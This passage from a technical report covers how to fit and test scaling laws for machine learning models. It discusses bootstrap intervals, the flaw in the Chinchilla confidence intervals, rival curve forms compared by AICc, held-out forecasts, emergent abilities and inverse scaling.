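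The method needs enough runs to represent all the runs the team might have made, and three are too few. Of the 27 equally likely ways to draw three runs from three, 3 pick the same run each time and give no slope. Another 18 contain only two different runs, so the line passes exactly through both, and the remaining 6 reproduce the original data. For the first three sizes of the worked ladder, every sample that gives a slope gives 0.064, 0.075 or 0.087, no matter how many samples the team draws, so the interval is just the range of slopes between pairs of points.

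Resampling the runs works even worse for a law with a floor, which needs at least three different runs to fit. With only three runs, every resample that contains all three gives the same curve, so the interval has zero width. With four runs, about a third of the resamples contain too few different runs to fit the law, and more than half contain exactly three, which the curve fits perfectly.

Another version keeps the sizes fixed and shuffles the residuals. *M3* (2026), which describes a model of trading in financial markets, used it on a grid of five model sizes and four amounts of data. The team fitted a law to the 20 losses, then added randomly drawn residuals to the fitted values and refitted the law, repeating these last two steps 2,000 times. The size exponent was 0.379, with a 95% interval from 0.259 to 0.510, so even a well-designed grid of 20 runs left the exponent uncertain by a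 factor of about two. A tenfold increase in parameters removes 45% of the loss that size can reduce at the low end of this interval and 69% at the high end.

*M3* states that its intervals assume the formula is right and leave out variation between repeated runs, because the team trained each configuration only once. Fitting five parameters to 20 points also pulls the curve towards those points, so the residuals understate the noise by about 13% unless the team rescales them. For a straight line fitted to four points, they understate it by about 29%.

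Some papers instead refit the law to subsets of the runs, which gives intervals that are too narrow because the subsets share most of their runs. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) used 100 random subsets, each containing 90% of its runs without repeats, and treated the small spread among the fits as a sign of stable estimates. In large samples, the spread from 90% subsets is only about a third of the real sampling error, and the spread from 80% subsets is about half. The paper's result shows that dropping a random tenth of the runs changes the estimates little, which is a useful check but doesn't establish a confidence interval.

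### The error in Hoffmann's intervals

The intervals for the best-known scaling law were wrong by a much larger factor. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent for how the best model size grows with compute. One of their three methods gave 0.46, with an 80% interval from 0.454 to 0.455. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found this interval implausibly narrow for a study with fewer than 500 runs.

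Hoffmann's team had not published its raw losses, so the researchers recovered them from a figure. They read each run's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the colour, which gave them 245 runs with losses accurate to about 0.01. They set aside five outliers that had been trained on very little data for their size, fitted the law again and drew 4,000 bootstrap samples. The standard error of the exponent was 0.018, so the 80% interval should have been about 50 times wider than the published one. Because errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, an interval as narrow as Hoffmann's would have required about 600,000 runs.

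One of the original paper's lead authors later traced the problem to averaging the Huber loss over the runs instead of summing it. This made the loss so small that the optimiser stopped too early. The same thing happened in every bootstrap sample, so the fitted parameters barely moved from their starting values and appeared very precise.

The early stop also affected the fitted law. The original values were E = 1.693, α = 0.339 and β = 0.285, and the refit gave E = 1.817, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. Both versions predict a loss of 2.53 for a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, but for a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the original predicts 1.79 and the refit 1.88. The original also implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter at the scale of Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann's team later trained. The refit implies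 about 20, which is the ratio the team used and is consistent with its other two methods.

The paper also introduced an error by rounding β to 0.28 from the 0.2849 in its source files. At 100 billion tokens, this inflates the data term by about 13%. Anyone who publishes a scaling law should therefore report more digits than the uncertainty seems to justify, because A and α (or B and β) are fitted together, and rounding one without adjusting the other changes the law's predictions.

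*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original analysis in several ways and found the advice to grow model size and data together robust. But the best ratio between them is still uncertain. With 240 runs to fit, Besiroglu and colleagues found that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter was consistent with the data for training runs of 10^26 operations or more. A team with a dozen runs in a new domain should expect more uncertainty.

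### Different curves that fit equally well

Even with a correct optimiser and a sound bootstrap, the data may not single out one curve. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) studied how far apart two laws can be while fitting a ladder almost equally well.

They first built an artificial ladder of ten runs that covered a 10,000-fold range of compute, with 2% noise. They generated the losses from a power law whose exponent changed from 0.47 to 0.33 partway along, a shape they chose because several simple laws would fit it. They then fitted a single power law with a floor from two different starting points. The two curves differed in misfit by less than 0.12%. At 300 times the largest compute in the ladder, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6.

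The disagreement about loss is smaller than that figure suggests. At the same distance, all the curves within 1% of the best possible misfit predicted losses between 0.120 and 0.239, a factor of two. When a curve is nearly flat, a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in scale. The three laws fitted to the four-size ladder also show this. The law with a floor of 1.75 predicts a loss of 2.16 at about 217 million parameters, and the law with a floor of 2.15 predicts it at about 52 billion. Forecasts of the compute needed to reach a target loss are therefore much less reliable than forecasts of the loss at a given scale.

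Since the artificial ladder was designed to be ambiguous, the results on real ladders matter more. Mlodozeniec and Frei took four real ladders from the literature, all for language models, with 81 to 149 runs each. They fitted Hoffmann's formula by the usual procedure, then looked for other values of its five numbers that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest training compute, the most extreme of these curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a target loss.

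Part of this spread reflects poor optimisation. The standard fits had a misfit 2% to 180% above the true minimum, and a better fit would have ruled out some of the alternatives. Using more starting points usually, but not always, narrowed the range. On the Llama 3 data, a grid of 32 starting points found a better fit than a grid of 3,125. However, the true range could be wider than the researchers found, because they used a local search to look for extreme curves.

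Their remedy is a method that finds the whole range of predictions from near-optimal curves. For a law with one input, it works as follows:

1. Rewrite the law as L = E + C·r^s. Here s is the logarithm of a model's scale divided by the smallest scale in the ladder, C is the height above the floor at that smallest scale, and r = e^(−α). Raising E, C or r now never lowers the predicted loss of any run.
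2. Take a box of possible values, meaning a range for each of the three numbers. The lowest corner of the box gives the lowest prediction for every run, and the highest corner gives the highest.
3. Compare these limits with the observed losses. If a loss lies outside the limits, every curve in the box misses it by at least the gap. Averaging the penalties for these gaps gives a misfit that no curve in the box can beat.
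4. Discard the box if that misfit is too high for any of its curves to be near-optimal. Otherwise cut it in half along its longest side and repeat.
5. To find the highest possible forecast, always examine the box with the highest prediction at the target scale. When every curve in that box is near-optimal, its top corner is the upper limit. A mirror-image search gives the lower limit.

One box for the four-size ladder has E between 1.0 and 1.5, C between 1.0 and 1.2, and r between 0.70 and 0.75 (an exponent between 0.29 and 0.36). The highest loss that any curve in the box predicts for the model with 64 million parameters is 1.86, at the corner where E, C and r are largest. The observed loss was 2.287, so every curve in the box is at least 18% too low for that model, and the search can discard them all at once.

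Mathematicians call this approach branch and bound. Unlike a grid of starting points, it is guaranteed not to miss any near-optimal curve within the starting box. For the artificial ladder, each limit took at most 45 seconds to compute. With five unknowns and a strict definition of near-optimal, the calculation exceeded the researchers' computing budget. Most ladders in new domains vary only one quantity and have three unknowns, so the method suits them well.

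The range this method produces depends on how much extra misfit the user chooses to accept, so it is not a confidence interval. The 1% used for the artificial ladder is strict. For a least-squares fit with ten points and three unknowns, a conventional 95% interval for one prediction includes roughly every curve whose squared error is up to 80% above the minimum. The method also treats each loss as exact, although new seeds would shift the points and the whole range.

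### Variation between repeats

All these margins describe one team's data, processed that team's way. Ding (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, measured what happens when other people repeat the work, using a class of 127 graduate students who followed the same written instructions. Each student took three of 18 datasets, trained up to six kinds of standard statistical model on seven amounts of data, and fitted a power law with a floor to each set of seven errors. The instructions fixed the random seed, so identical choices would have produced identical exponents.

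Among students who had the same dataset and kind of model, the standard deviation of the exponent averaged 14% of its mean. Ding attributes the spread to steps that the instructions left open, such as how to fill in missing values or convert categories into numbers. The spread was below 5% in about half of the 71 combinations of dataset and model, but 30% or more in 10 of them. Ding thinks these large spreads are more likely to come from programming mistakes than from reasonable differences of judgement.

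Ding recommends treating a difference of less than about 15% between two exponents as unproven. The figure comes from small tabular datasets and models such as decision trees, so it may not carry over to neural networks. It also leaves out seed noise and differences in tuning, which would both widen the spread. A new field has few agreed conventions for preparing its data, and one team's standard error cannot include the variation that another team's choices would introduce.

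## Testing the curve against rivals and unseen runs

A curve can pass close to every point and still be wrong, as the four-size ladder in the previous section showed. Two tests are harder to pass by accident. A team can compare the curve with rivals fitted to the same runs, and it can use the curve to predict the loss of a larger run before training it.

### Lessons from older power laws

Statisticians learned to distrust good fits through work on a different kind of power law. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) studies distributions, which describe how often each value of a quantity occurs. City populations, for example, include many small towns and a few huge cities. A scaling law for error instead relates two measured quantities, such as a model's size and its loss.

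The researchers drew 100 values from each of three distributions: a power law, an exponential and a log-normal (in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve). All three samples looked roughly straight on log-log axes. Clauset and colleagues therefore recommend three steps:

1. Estimate the exponent, and the smallest value above which the power law holds.
2. Generate many artificial data sets from the fitted law and refit the law to each. Reject the law if at most 10% of them lie further from their own fit than the real data do.
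3. Compare the law with rival formulas by calculating how probable each makes the data.

With 100 values or fewer, all three kinds of sample typically passed the second step, so a pass means little when data are scarce.

Some of their advice does not apply to error curves. They warn against fitting a line to a log-log histogram, which in one test gave an exponent of 1.19 when the true value was 2.5. That error comes from sorting values into bins, which a ladder of runs doesn't require. The threshold of 100 values doesn't apply either, because each measured loss is averaged over a lot of test data and is far more precise than one random draw.

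The second step does carry over. A team can simulate ladders from its fitted law, add the seed noise it has measured, and refit each one. For the four-size ladder with 2% noise, about 35% of ladders simulated from a straight line would fit as badly as the real losses do, so the test does not reject the line. With 1% noise, fewer than 2% would, so a team that has measured its noise can reject a line that looks fine by eye.

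In 2012 Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter complained more broadly in *Science*, again mainly about distributions. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Rah Power Laws*, they wrote that the data behind reported power laws are "typically insufficient" and that researchers almost never understand the mechanism well enough. They added that most of the laws Clauset and colleagues examined had failed the tests. Overcoming Bias disputed this last point, and Clauset's own summary is milder. He reported that some of the 24 data sets were consistent with a power law and others were not.

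A common rule of thumb is that a power law should look straight over at least two orders of magnitude on both axes. Scaling laws for loss cannot meet this standard on the loss axis. With an exponent of 0.1, cutting the loss a hundredfold would take 10^20 times the parameters. On the size axis, the rule is a reasonable minimum, and the four-size ladder falls short of it because it spans only a factor of 64.

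Barkeshli and colleagues trained models to predict random walks, sequences with none of the structure of language, and got power laws that fitted nearly as well as those for real text. A good fit is therefore weak evidence of why the loss falls, and without knowing why, we have less reason to expect the same curve at larger sizes.

### The rival curves

At least five curves are worth considering for any ladder. The last column shows each curve's predicted loss for a 64-billion-parameter model when fitted to the noiseless losses of the four-size ladder. The true loss for that model is 2.04.

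| Curve | Loss at size N | Fitted numbers | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | a − b·ln N | 2 | 1.06 |
| Power law without a floor | A·N^(−α) | 2 | 1.44 |
| Power law with a floor | E + A·N^(−α) | 3 | 2.04 |
| Plateau | A·N^(−α) up to some size, then constant | 3 | 2.29 if it starts at 64 million |
| Broken power law | see below | 6 | too few runs to fit |

A log-linear curve falls by the same amount with every tenfold increase in size. It cannot hold forever, since in this example it reaches a loss of zero at about 33 trillion parameters, but within the ladder it predicts the losses with an error of only about 2%. The plateau is the most important rival for anyone deciding whether to pay for a larger model, because it means that further growth would not lower the loss.

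In a broken power law, the exponent changes partway along. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* gives the version with one break, which Caballero and colleagues introduced in 2023. In this report's notation, that formula is

L(N) = E + A·N^(−α)·(1 + (N/d)^(1/f))^(−c·f)

The break is at size d. The excess loss falls with exponent α well below d and α + c well above it, and f sets how gradual the change is. Each further break adds three more parameters, as *Practical Scaling Laws* notes, so a curve with enough breaks can fit almost anything.

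Some researchers use the name for a simpler formula. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) adds two power laws to a shared floor, for a total of five parameters. The term with the smaller exponent dominates at large scales, so this version can describe a curve that becomes shallower but not steeper.

How strongly a better fit supports a curve depends on which rivals it was compared with. Barkeshli and colleagues compared their power laws with exponential curves, which also have a floor and three fitted numbers. When they varied the amount of data, the power laws had a mean squared error 50 to 100 times lower. This is good evidence against an exponential, but it doesn't test for a break in the power law.

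### Comparing curves with AICc

A curve with more fitted numbers can follow the noise more closely, so the smallest error is not a fair way to choose. The corrected Akaike information criterion, or AICc, adds a penalty for each fitted number. For a least-squares fit it is

AICc = n·ln(MSE) + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

Here n is the number of data points, k is the number of fitted parameters, and MSE is the curve's mean squared error on those points. (Some software counts the noise level as one more parameter.) The curve with the lower score is better supported. A difference of 2 is weak evidence, since it makes that curve only about 2.7 times as well supported as its rival, while a difference of 10 makes it about 150 times as well supported.

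The last term corrects for small samples, and it is large when there are few points. With 20 points, adding a floor to a power law lowers AICc only if it cuts the mean squared error by more than about 13%. That threshold rises to 63% with seven points and 98% with five. With four points, the correction for the law with three fitted numbers divides by zero, so AICc cannot compare the two laws.

If a team has measured its noise with repeated seeds, it can use a version without the correction, which is the sum of squared errors divided by the noise variance, plus 2k. For the four-size ladder with 2% noise, the straight line scores 6.1 and the true law 6.0, effectively a tie, even though their long-range forecasts differ widely.

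AICc also has limits that more runs do not remove. It ranks only the curves a team has tried, so the top-ranked curve may still fit badly. It also scores curves only on runs within the ladder, so it does not test whether they behave sensibly outside it.

### A broken law in materials science

Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026), in *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, used AICc to choose between four curves. They trained neural networks to predict how metals respond to light from their crystal structure, using more than 200,000 simulated materials. They used seven training set sizes, from 2,500 to 160,000 materials, and averaged three runs at each. Separately, they used seven network sizes, from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters.

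For scaling with data, a broken power law scored best for all three network designs. In one design it scored −57.7 (lower is better), against −36.2 for a simple power law and −29.2 for a power law with a floor. Adding the floor did not improve the fit, because the difference between the last two scores is exactly the penalty of 7 for fitting one extra parameter to seven data points. Großmann and colleagues expected no floor because their simulated data contain no randomness, so in this case knowing the mechanism helped to choose the curve.

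The curve became steeper after the break, with the exponent rising from 0.15–0.18 to 0.38–0.42 once the training set passed roughly 27,000 to 52,000 materials. A team that had stopped at 20,000 materials would have had four points on a nearly straight line. Extending that line to 160,000 materials would have overestimated the loss by about 25%, according to the fitted curve for the same design.

Poor tuning is an unlikely cause of this break. The researchers tuned their settings only at 20,000 materials. If those settings suited the smallest and largest training sets less well, both ends of the curve would sit too high, making the curve steeper at first and shallower later, the opposite of what they found. The shape of the curve did depend on network size. With about a million parameters the data followed a simple power law, while the smallest networks levelled off and the largest showed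 the break.

For network size, a power law with a floor had the best AICc in two of the three designs, and a broken law had a slightly better one in the third. The researchers used the power law with a floor for all three so that they could compare them. This was a reasonable choice because the difference in the third design was under 1.5 points, too small to show which form was better.

### A strict test on child-scale language models

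In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) specified in advance what would count as an adequate fit. They trained small language models on transcripts of speech recorded around young children and on artificial dialogues written for a two-year-old. They used eight dataset sizes from 25,000 to 3.2 million words, with three random samples of text at each size and three seeds for each sample.

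Before looking at the results, they fixed five criteria for a power law with a floor:

- **Stable numbers:** the exponent had to lie between 0.05 and 1.5, with an uncertainty of at most half its value, and different starting points for the fit had to agree.
- **Rivals:** the law had to beat a log-linear curve by at least 2 AICc points, and trail a log-linear curve with an added squared term by no more than 2.
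- **Closeness:** the weighted R², which gives more precise points more influence, had to reach 0.98, with no large outliers and no long run of points on one side of the curve.
- **Missing sizes:** when they left out each amount of text in turn and refitted, the law had to predict at least seven of the eight to within two standard deviations.
- **Repeats:** separate fits to the three selections of text had to agree with the combined fit.

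None of the main fits passed, for either source or either model size. For the smaller model trained on real speech, the log-linear curve had a better AICc than the power law (58.5 versus 71.9, where lower is better), and the power law typically predicted at most two of the eight missing amounts. Its weighted R² was still 0.965, which many papers would present as strong support.

The penalty for fitting the floor accounts for only 6 to 9 points of that 13.4-point gap, depending on whether the noise level counts as a fitted number. The power law therefore fit the measured losses worse even without the penalty. It has to flatten as data grows, which worsens the fit if the losses keep falling at a steady rate or faster.

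Feng and Frank conclude only that this law did not describe these curves. Their training settings may have contributed to the poor fit. They tested seven alternative settings on part of the range, and the original settings were not the best in any of 20 comparisons. Since poor tuning can bend a curve, a better-tuned series of runs might pass the same criteria. The log-linear curve did better, but that doesn't justify extending it, because it too must fail eventually.

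The procedure is a good example to follow in a new domain, even though the result was negative. A team that chooses the rival curves and thresholds after seeing the plot can nearly always find a test that its preferred curve passes.

### Predicting a larger run

A held-out run tests what most people want from a scaling law, its forecast for a model that nobody has trained. To judge the result, the team needs to know how large a miss chance alone could produce. For a straight line on log-log axes, the standard error of a forecast in log loss is

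σ·√(1 + 1/n + (x* − x̄)²/Σ(x − x̄)²)

Here x* is the logarithm of the new model's size, and σ, n, x and x̄ have the same meanings as before. The 1 accounts for the seed noise of the new run, 1/n for the uncertainty in the height of the line, and the last term for the uncertainty in its slope. The last term grows as x* moves away from x̄, the centre of the ladder.

The formula follows from the weights Lourie and colleagues used to plan how a team should divide its tuning. For four evenly spaced sizes and a forecast one step further, the measured log losses have weights of −1/2, 0, 1/2 and 1. The squares of these weights add up to 1.5, which is also the sum of the last two terms under the root. The new run's own noise adds 1, for a total of 2.5.

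For the four-size ladder, whose largest model has 64 million parameters, the next table shows how clearly one held-out run would separate the straight line from the true law when the noise is known to be 2%.

| New run | True loss | Straight-line forecast | Gap in log loss | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 million (4 times larger) | 2.19 | 2.06 | 0.061 | 0.032 | 1.9 |
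| 1.02 billion (16 times) | 2.13 | 1.88 | 0.121 | 0.038 | 3.1 |
| 4.1 billion (64 times) | 2.08 | 1.72 | 0.191 | 0.046 | 4.1 |

If the team rejects the line when its forecast misses by more than 1.96 standard errors, it will detect the error only about half the time with a run four times larger, and about 88% of the time with a run 16 times larger. The larger run works better because the gap between the two laws grows faster than the uncertainty of the forecast.

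Repeats can achieve the same power with less compute. Suppose the team trains four seeds at every size in the ladder and four more at 256 million parameters. This halves the noise and raises the separation from 1.9 to 3.8 standard errors. If data grows in proportion to model size, this design uses about a quarter of the total compute needed for the original ladder and one run at 1.02 billion parameters, but it tests the law over a shorter extrapolation.

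The team also has to measure its noise separately. If it estimates the noise from the scatter around the line, the line's misfit inflates the estimate from 2% to nearly 3%. With only two degrees of freedom, the threshold also rises to 4.30 standard errors. Even the run at 4.1 billion parameters would then typically miss the line by only 2.9 standard errors, so the team would not reject the wrong line.

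### What makes a held-out test fair

The team should record its forecast and margin before the large run begins, and train that run under the conditions the law describes. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* shows why both matter. The researchers fitted laws for CLIP and MaMMUT, two kinds of model that learn from captioned images, and used runs with up to 3 billion training examples to forecast how accurately models trained on 12.8 billion would label photographs.

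The scaling law predicted an accuracy of 79.6% for CLIP, with a 95% interval from 78.8% to 80.4%, and the measured accuracy was 79.2%. For MaMMUT it predicted 82.0%, with an interval from 81.5% to 82.6%, but the measured accuracy was 80.3%. The researchers attributed the miss to repeated data. The law assumed little or no repetition, but training on 12.8 billion examples required about nine passes over a dataset of 1.4 billion.

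This explanation is plausible, but the CLIP model repeated its data just as much and landed inside its interval. Since both runs repeated data, neither was a clean test of a law for fresh data. The CLIP test was also not blind, since another team had already published the result. The intervals reflect only the uncertainty of the fitted curve and leave out the noise of the new run (the 1 in the formula above), so they are somewhat too narrow for judging a single model, although the MaMMUT miss was about three times the margin.

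### What a successful forecast leaves open

A scaling law can pass a held-out test and still give unreliable forecasts at much larger scales. The law that Lourie and colleagues fitted to their small models had a typical error of only about 0.004 bits per character at 268 million parameters. But when they fitted curves to separate samples of 128 small-scale runs, the curves diverged beyond that size. Far beyond the data, a forecast is almost entirely an estimate of the loss floor, and those estimates varied greatly between samples.

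Assuming that two designs share the same performance floor can reverse a practical decision. Lourie and colleagues compared two positions for a transformer's normalisation layers by fitting scaling laws at 4 and 34 million parameters and testing them at 134 million. With a separate floor for each design, the fitted curves predicted that the older position would overtake the newer one at sizes beyond those tested, but with a shared floor they predicted that the newer position would stay ahead. Both analyses predicted the held-out results about equally well, so the test could not establish which assumption was better. The researchers favoured the newer position because it performed better near the tested sizes and was easier to tune.

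The four-size ladder has the same problem. The three laws from the previous section, with floors of 1.75, 2 and 2.15, predict losses of 2.05, 2.13 and 2.20 at 1.02 billion parameters. A run at that size would probably rule out the straight line, but with 2% noise it could not reliably identify the right floor.

### How much data it takes to tell exponents apart

A team can work out before training whether its design could distinguish between two rival laws. *Detectability limits of scaling laws* (Kirkley, 2026) does this for cities and organisms, where an output that follows a scaling law grows as a power of size. For example, a city's total income may grow slightly faster than its population. Competing theories often predict exponents that differ by only 0.05 to 0.1.

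Each city may have its own multiplier, because of its industries or location. With one observation per city, adjusting the multipliers can cancel any change in the exponent, so a snapshot cannot distinguish between two exponents however many cities it covers. Only changes in a city's size over time can help distinguish them.

Kirkley applied this to 381 US metropolitan areas from 1969 to 2019. Separating two exponents 0.05 apart would take about two decades of records with the best possible method, and nearly four with the standard one. For a single city, it would take centuries to millennia. One reason is that a city richer than its size suggests tends to stay that way for decades, so each year adds little new information. Treating the yearly deviations as independent would overstate the precision sixfold.

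The exponent for income was 1.071 across cities at a single point in time but 1.013 within cities over time, and the latter is consistent with simple proportionality. Kirkley suggests that productive people move to large cities, which would make city size appear to raise income more than it does. Among mammals, five orders differed clearly in their multipliers for metabolic rate, but any differences in their exponents were too small to detect.

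These record lengths do not apply directly to machine learning. Researchers can set a model's size, keep the rest of the training recipe fixed and repeat a run with a fresh seed, none of which is possible with a city. The models in one team's ladder also share a single multiplier, so researchers can estimate the exponent from one run per size.

By Kirkley's standard of two standard errors, the four-size ladder with 1% noise can distinguish exponents about 0.006 apart if there is no floor. If the team also has to estimate a floor, the exponents must be about 0.17 apart, so the ladder can't settle most disputes over exponents.

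Plotting published models from different laboratories on one chart has the same problem as snapshots. Each laboratory has its own data and tuning, and so its own multiplier. If the best-funded laboratories also build the largest models, the slope will exaggerate the effect of size, as it does for cities. Checkpoints from a single run resemble a city's yearly records. A run that starts better than the trend may stay there, so counting each checkpoint as an independent point makes the exponent look more certain than it is.

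## From falling loss to better performance on the task

A scaling law can predict loss correctly and still mislead people about what a larger model will be able to do. Loss is an average over all the test data, while users often care about a few cases. Suppose the team modelling river heights trains a larger model, and its squared error falls from 1.00 to 0.80 on ordinary days but doubles from 5 to 10 on flood days. If one day in a hundred has a flood, the average loss falls by 14%, from 1.04 to 0.89, even though the model has become worse at predicting floods, which is what the team built it to do.

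A level 5 claim depends on lower loss leading to better performance on the task metric. This can fail if the metric has a threshold, if the task rewards something that training does not, or if the test data differ from the training data.

### Metrics with a threshold

Many tasks give no credit for partial success. If a job takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 12% of its jobs (0.9^20). At 99% per step, it finishes about 82%.

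If L is the cross-entropy loss per step, the chance of getting one step right is e^(−L). If errors are independent, the chance of getting K steps right in a row is e^(−K·L). Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used this arithmetic in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* to explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly. The table applies it to an invented family of models whose loss per step halves with every tenfold increase in parameters, which is a power law with an exponent of 0.30 and no floor.

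| Parameters | Loss per step | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.80 | 45% | 0.00001% |
| 10 million | 0.40 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 100 million | 0.20 | 82% | 1.8% |
| 1 billion | 0.10 | 90% | 14% |
| 10 billion | 0.05 | 95% | 37% |
| 100 billion | 0.025 | 98% | 61% |

A team that tried each model on 100 jobs would probably see no successes from the two smallest models and about two from the third. It might conclude that size hardly helps, even though the loss has been falling along a straight line on a log-log plot. The team would need about 3,000 jobs to expect even one success from the model with 10 million parameters. If the loss per step has a floor of even 0.02, no model will finish more than 67% of the jobs.

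Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not independent. A model that succeeds on 90% of steps would finish about 12% of 20-step jobs if its errors were independent. If it instead failed every step of one job in ten and made no mistakes in the others, it would finish 90%. The average success rate per step is therefore not enough to predict success on the whole job. Robot success rates have the same problem.

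The debate about sudden abilities began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected the network's design or training objective, but Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without a major change of design. Wei, Tay and colleagues also noted that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual gains. On six emergent tasks, the loss improved even while the scores stayed near chance.

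Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, the jump became a smooth rise. In response, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reported that performance on two exam benchmarks still jumped once the loss fell below a certain level, even under continuous metrics. The choice of metric thus explains many of the jumps, though probably not all. Whatever causes a jump, if every model in a ladder scores at chance, the team can't tell from those scores when performance will start to rise, so it needs a finer metric that is already improving.

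### Tasks that reward something else

Language models learn to predict text, and sometimes the most likely text is the wrong answer. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Eleven of the 99 submissions won prizes. In one winner, Memo Trap, the model must write a phrase that begins like a famous quotation but ends differently. Larger models are more likely to complete the original quotation, seemingly because they rely more on memorised text. The organisers suggested three other causes: models imitate flawed reasoning in their training text, they solve an easier task that resembles the real one, or examples in the prompt mislead them. The entrants were looking for tasks like these, so the contest does not show how common such tasks are.

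Some of these trends later reversed. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested the 11 tasks on PaLM, which was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Only four tasks still got steadily worse with size. Six were U-shaped, with performance falling and then recovering, and one improved throughout. The researchers tentatively suggest that small models can do neither the real task nor the easier one, medium-sized models do the easier one instead, and large models can ignore it. On some U-shaped tasks, the largest model was still no better than the smallest. McKenzie and colleagues also found a task where performance first improved with size and then declined, so even the direction of a trend may not hold for models larger than those tested.

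The problem also occurs in newer models. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) lists 13 subtasks, including jigsaw puzzles, on which a larger vision-language model did worse than a smaller one in at least three of four model families. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that larger models did worse than smaller ones on 115 of 1,485 questions from five benchmarks. Both studies selected these cases because the larger models did worse, so some are probably due to chance, and overall scores may still rise with size. Protein models have a related problem, because predicting natural sequences well is different from predicting what a mutation does.

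### Test data unlike the training data

Two models with equal loss on general text can differ widely on a particular task. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of the same 417-million-parameter network, one on web pages selected for educational value and the other on a broader collection of web text. Both had an average loss of 3.58 across five collections of general text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the first had a loss of 2.24 and the second 5.33. On HellaSwag, which tests for the most sensible way to continue a passage, the second had a slightly lower loss (2.95 against 3.02).

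The choice of text for measuring loss can also change which training data looks better, even when the models stay the same. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, by how well they answered questions about a conversation at a given loss. RedPajama looked better when the researchers measured loss on C4, but C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code.

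### How many tasks scale predictably

Lourie, Hu and Cho also tried to count how often the link holds. For 46 language tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, they plotted the models' scores against their loss. They called a task predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as an exponential. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, qualified. On the others, scores got worse as loss fell, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or rose suddenly along an S-shaped curve.

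The other 61% includes tasks on which models did improve, because a sudden rise did not count as predictable. The researchers give no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so someone else might sort the tasks differently. The tasks came from well-known benchmarks and were not a random sample. Even a random sample of 46 tasks would leave a 95% interval of roughly 26% to 54% for the predictable share.

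Some of the irregularity came from how the tests were set up. The researchers compared ten of the tasks with results from a second study. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of common sense, changed direction in one study but scaled cleanly in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend across a narrow range of losses but a clearer one across a wider range. The researchers excluded another task because the testing software had the wrong answers. A team in a new domain should rule out such problems before concluding that an ability does not scale.

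### When the metric reverses the trend

Merrill, Lee and Karger (May 2026) showed in *Is Capability a Liability?* that two reasonable metrics can lead to opposite conclusions about the same forecasts. They asked language models to predict quantities in a simulated strategy game, such as the size of a treasury or a population. Each forecast consisted of five values, ranging from the model's 10th percentile to its 90th. The researchers measured the models' capability with an index of benchmark scores.

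They scored the forecasts in two ways. The Brier score uses one threshold, such as a given treasury value, and squares the gap between the forecast probability of exceeding it and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, adds up this error over every possible threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 and the treasury reaches 1,200. A model that gives a 90% chance of passing 1,000 gets a better Brier score than one that gives 80%. But if the first model also gives a 10% chance of passing 20,000, and the second a 10% chance of passing 2,000, the first will probably have a much worse CRPS.

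This is roughly what happened with the more capable models. For the four quantities that often declined during the game, the rank correlation between capability and accuracy at the longest horizon was +0.50 by the Brier score and −0.50 by CRPS, across the same 28 models. The more capable models extended growth trends further, so their highest forecasts were far too high when growth stopped.

Simulated epidemics helped to isolate the cause. When cases grew exponentially and then fell, more capable models had worse CRPS (a correlation of −0.62). When growth was linear before a similar fall, they had better CRPS (+0.61). On 1,339 real series of measles cases in American states before vaccination, more capable models had better CRPS two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse CRPS at 20 weeks (−0.41). For influenza, which rises less sharply, capability and CRPS had no clear relation.

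The 95% interval for measles at 20 weeks runs from −0.69 to −0.03, so the strength of the effect is very uncertain. Models from different companies also differ in their data and training, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a larger one. Within the Llama 3.1 family, the researchers found that both greater size and the extra training that turns a raw model into an assistant made forecasts of the simulated epidemics worse. These results don't show that better models forecast worse in general, but a team that reports only a threshold metric could miss a serious decline in forecast quality on series that grow fast and then crash.

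### Rebuilding the link

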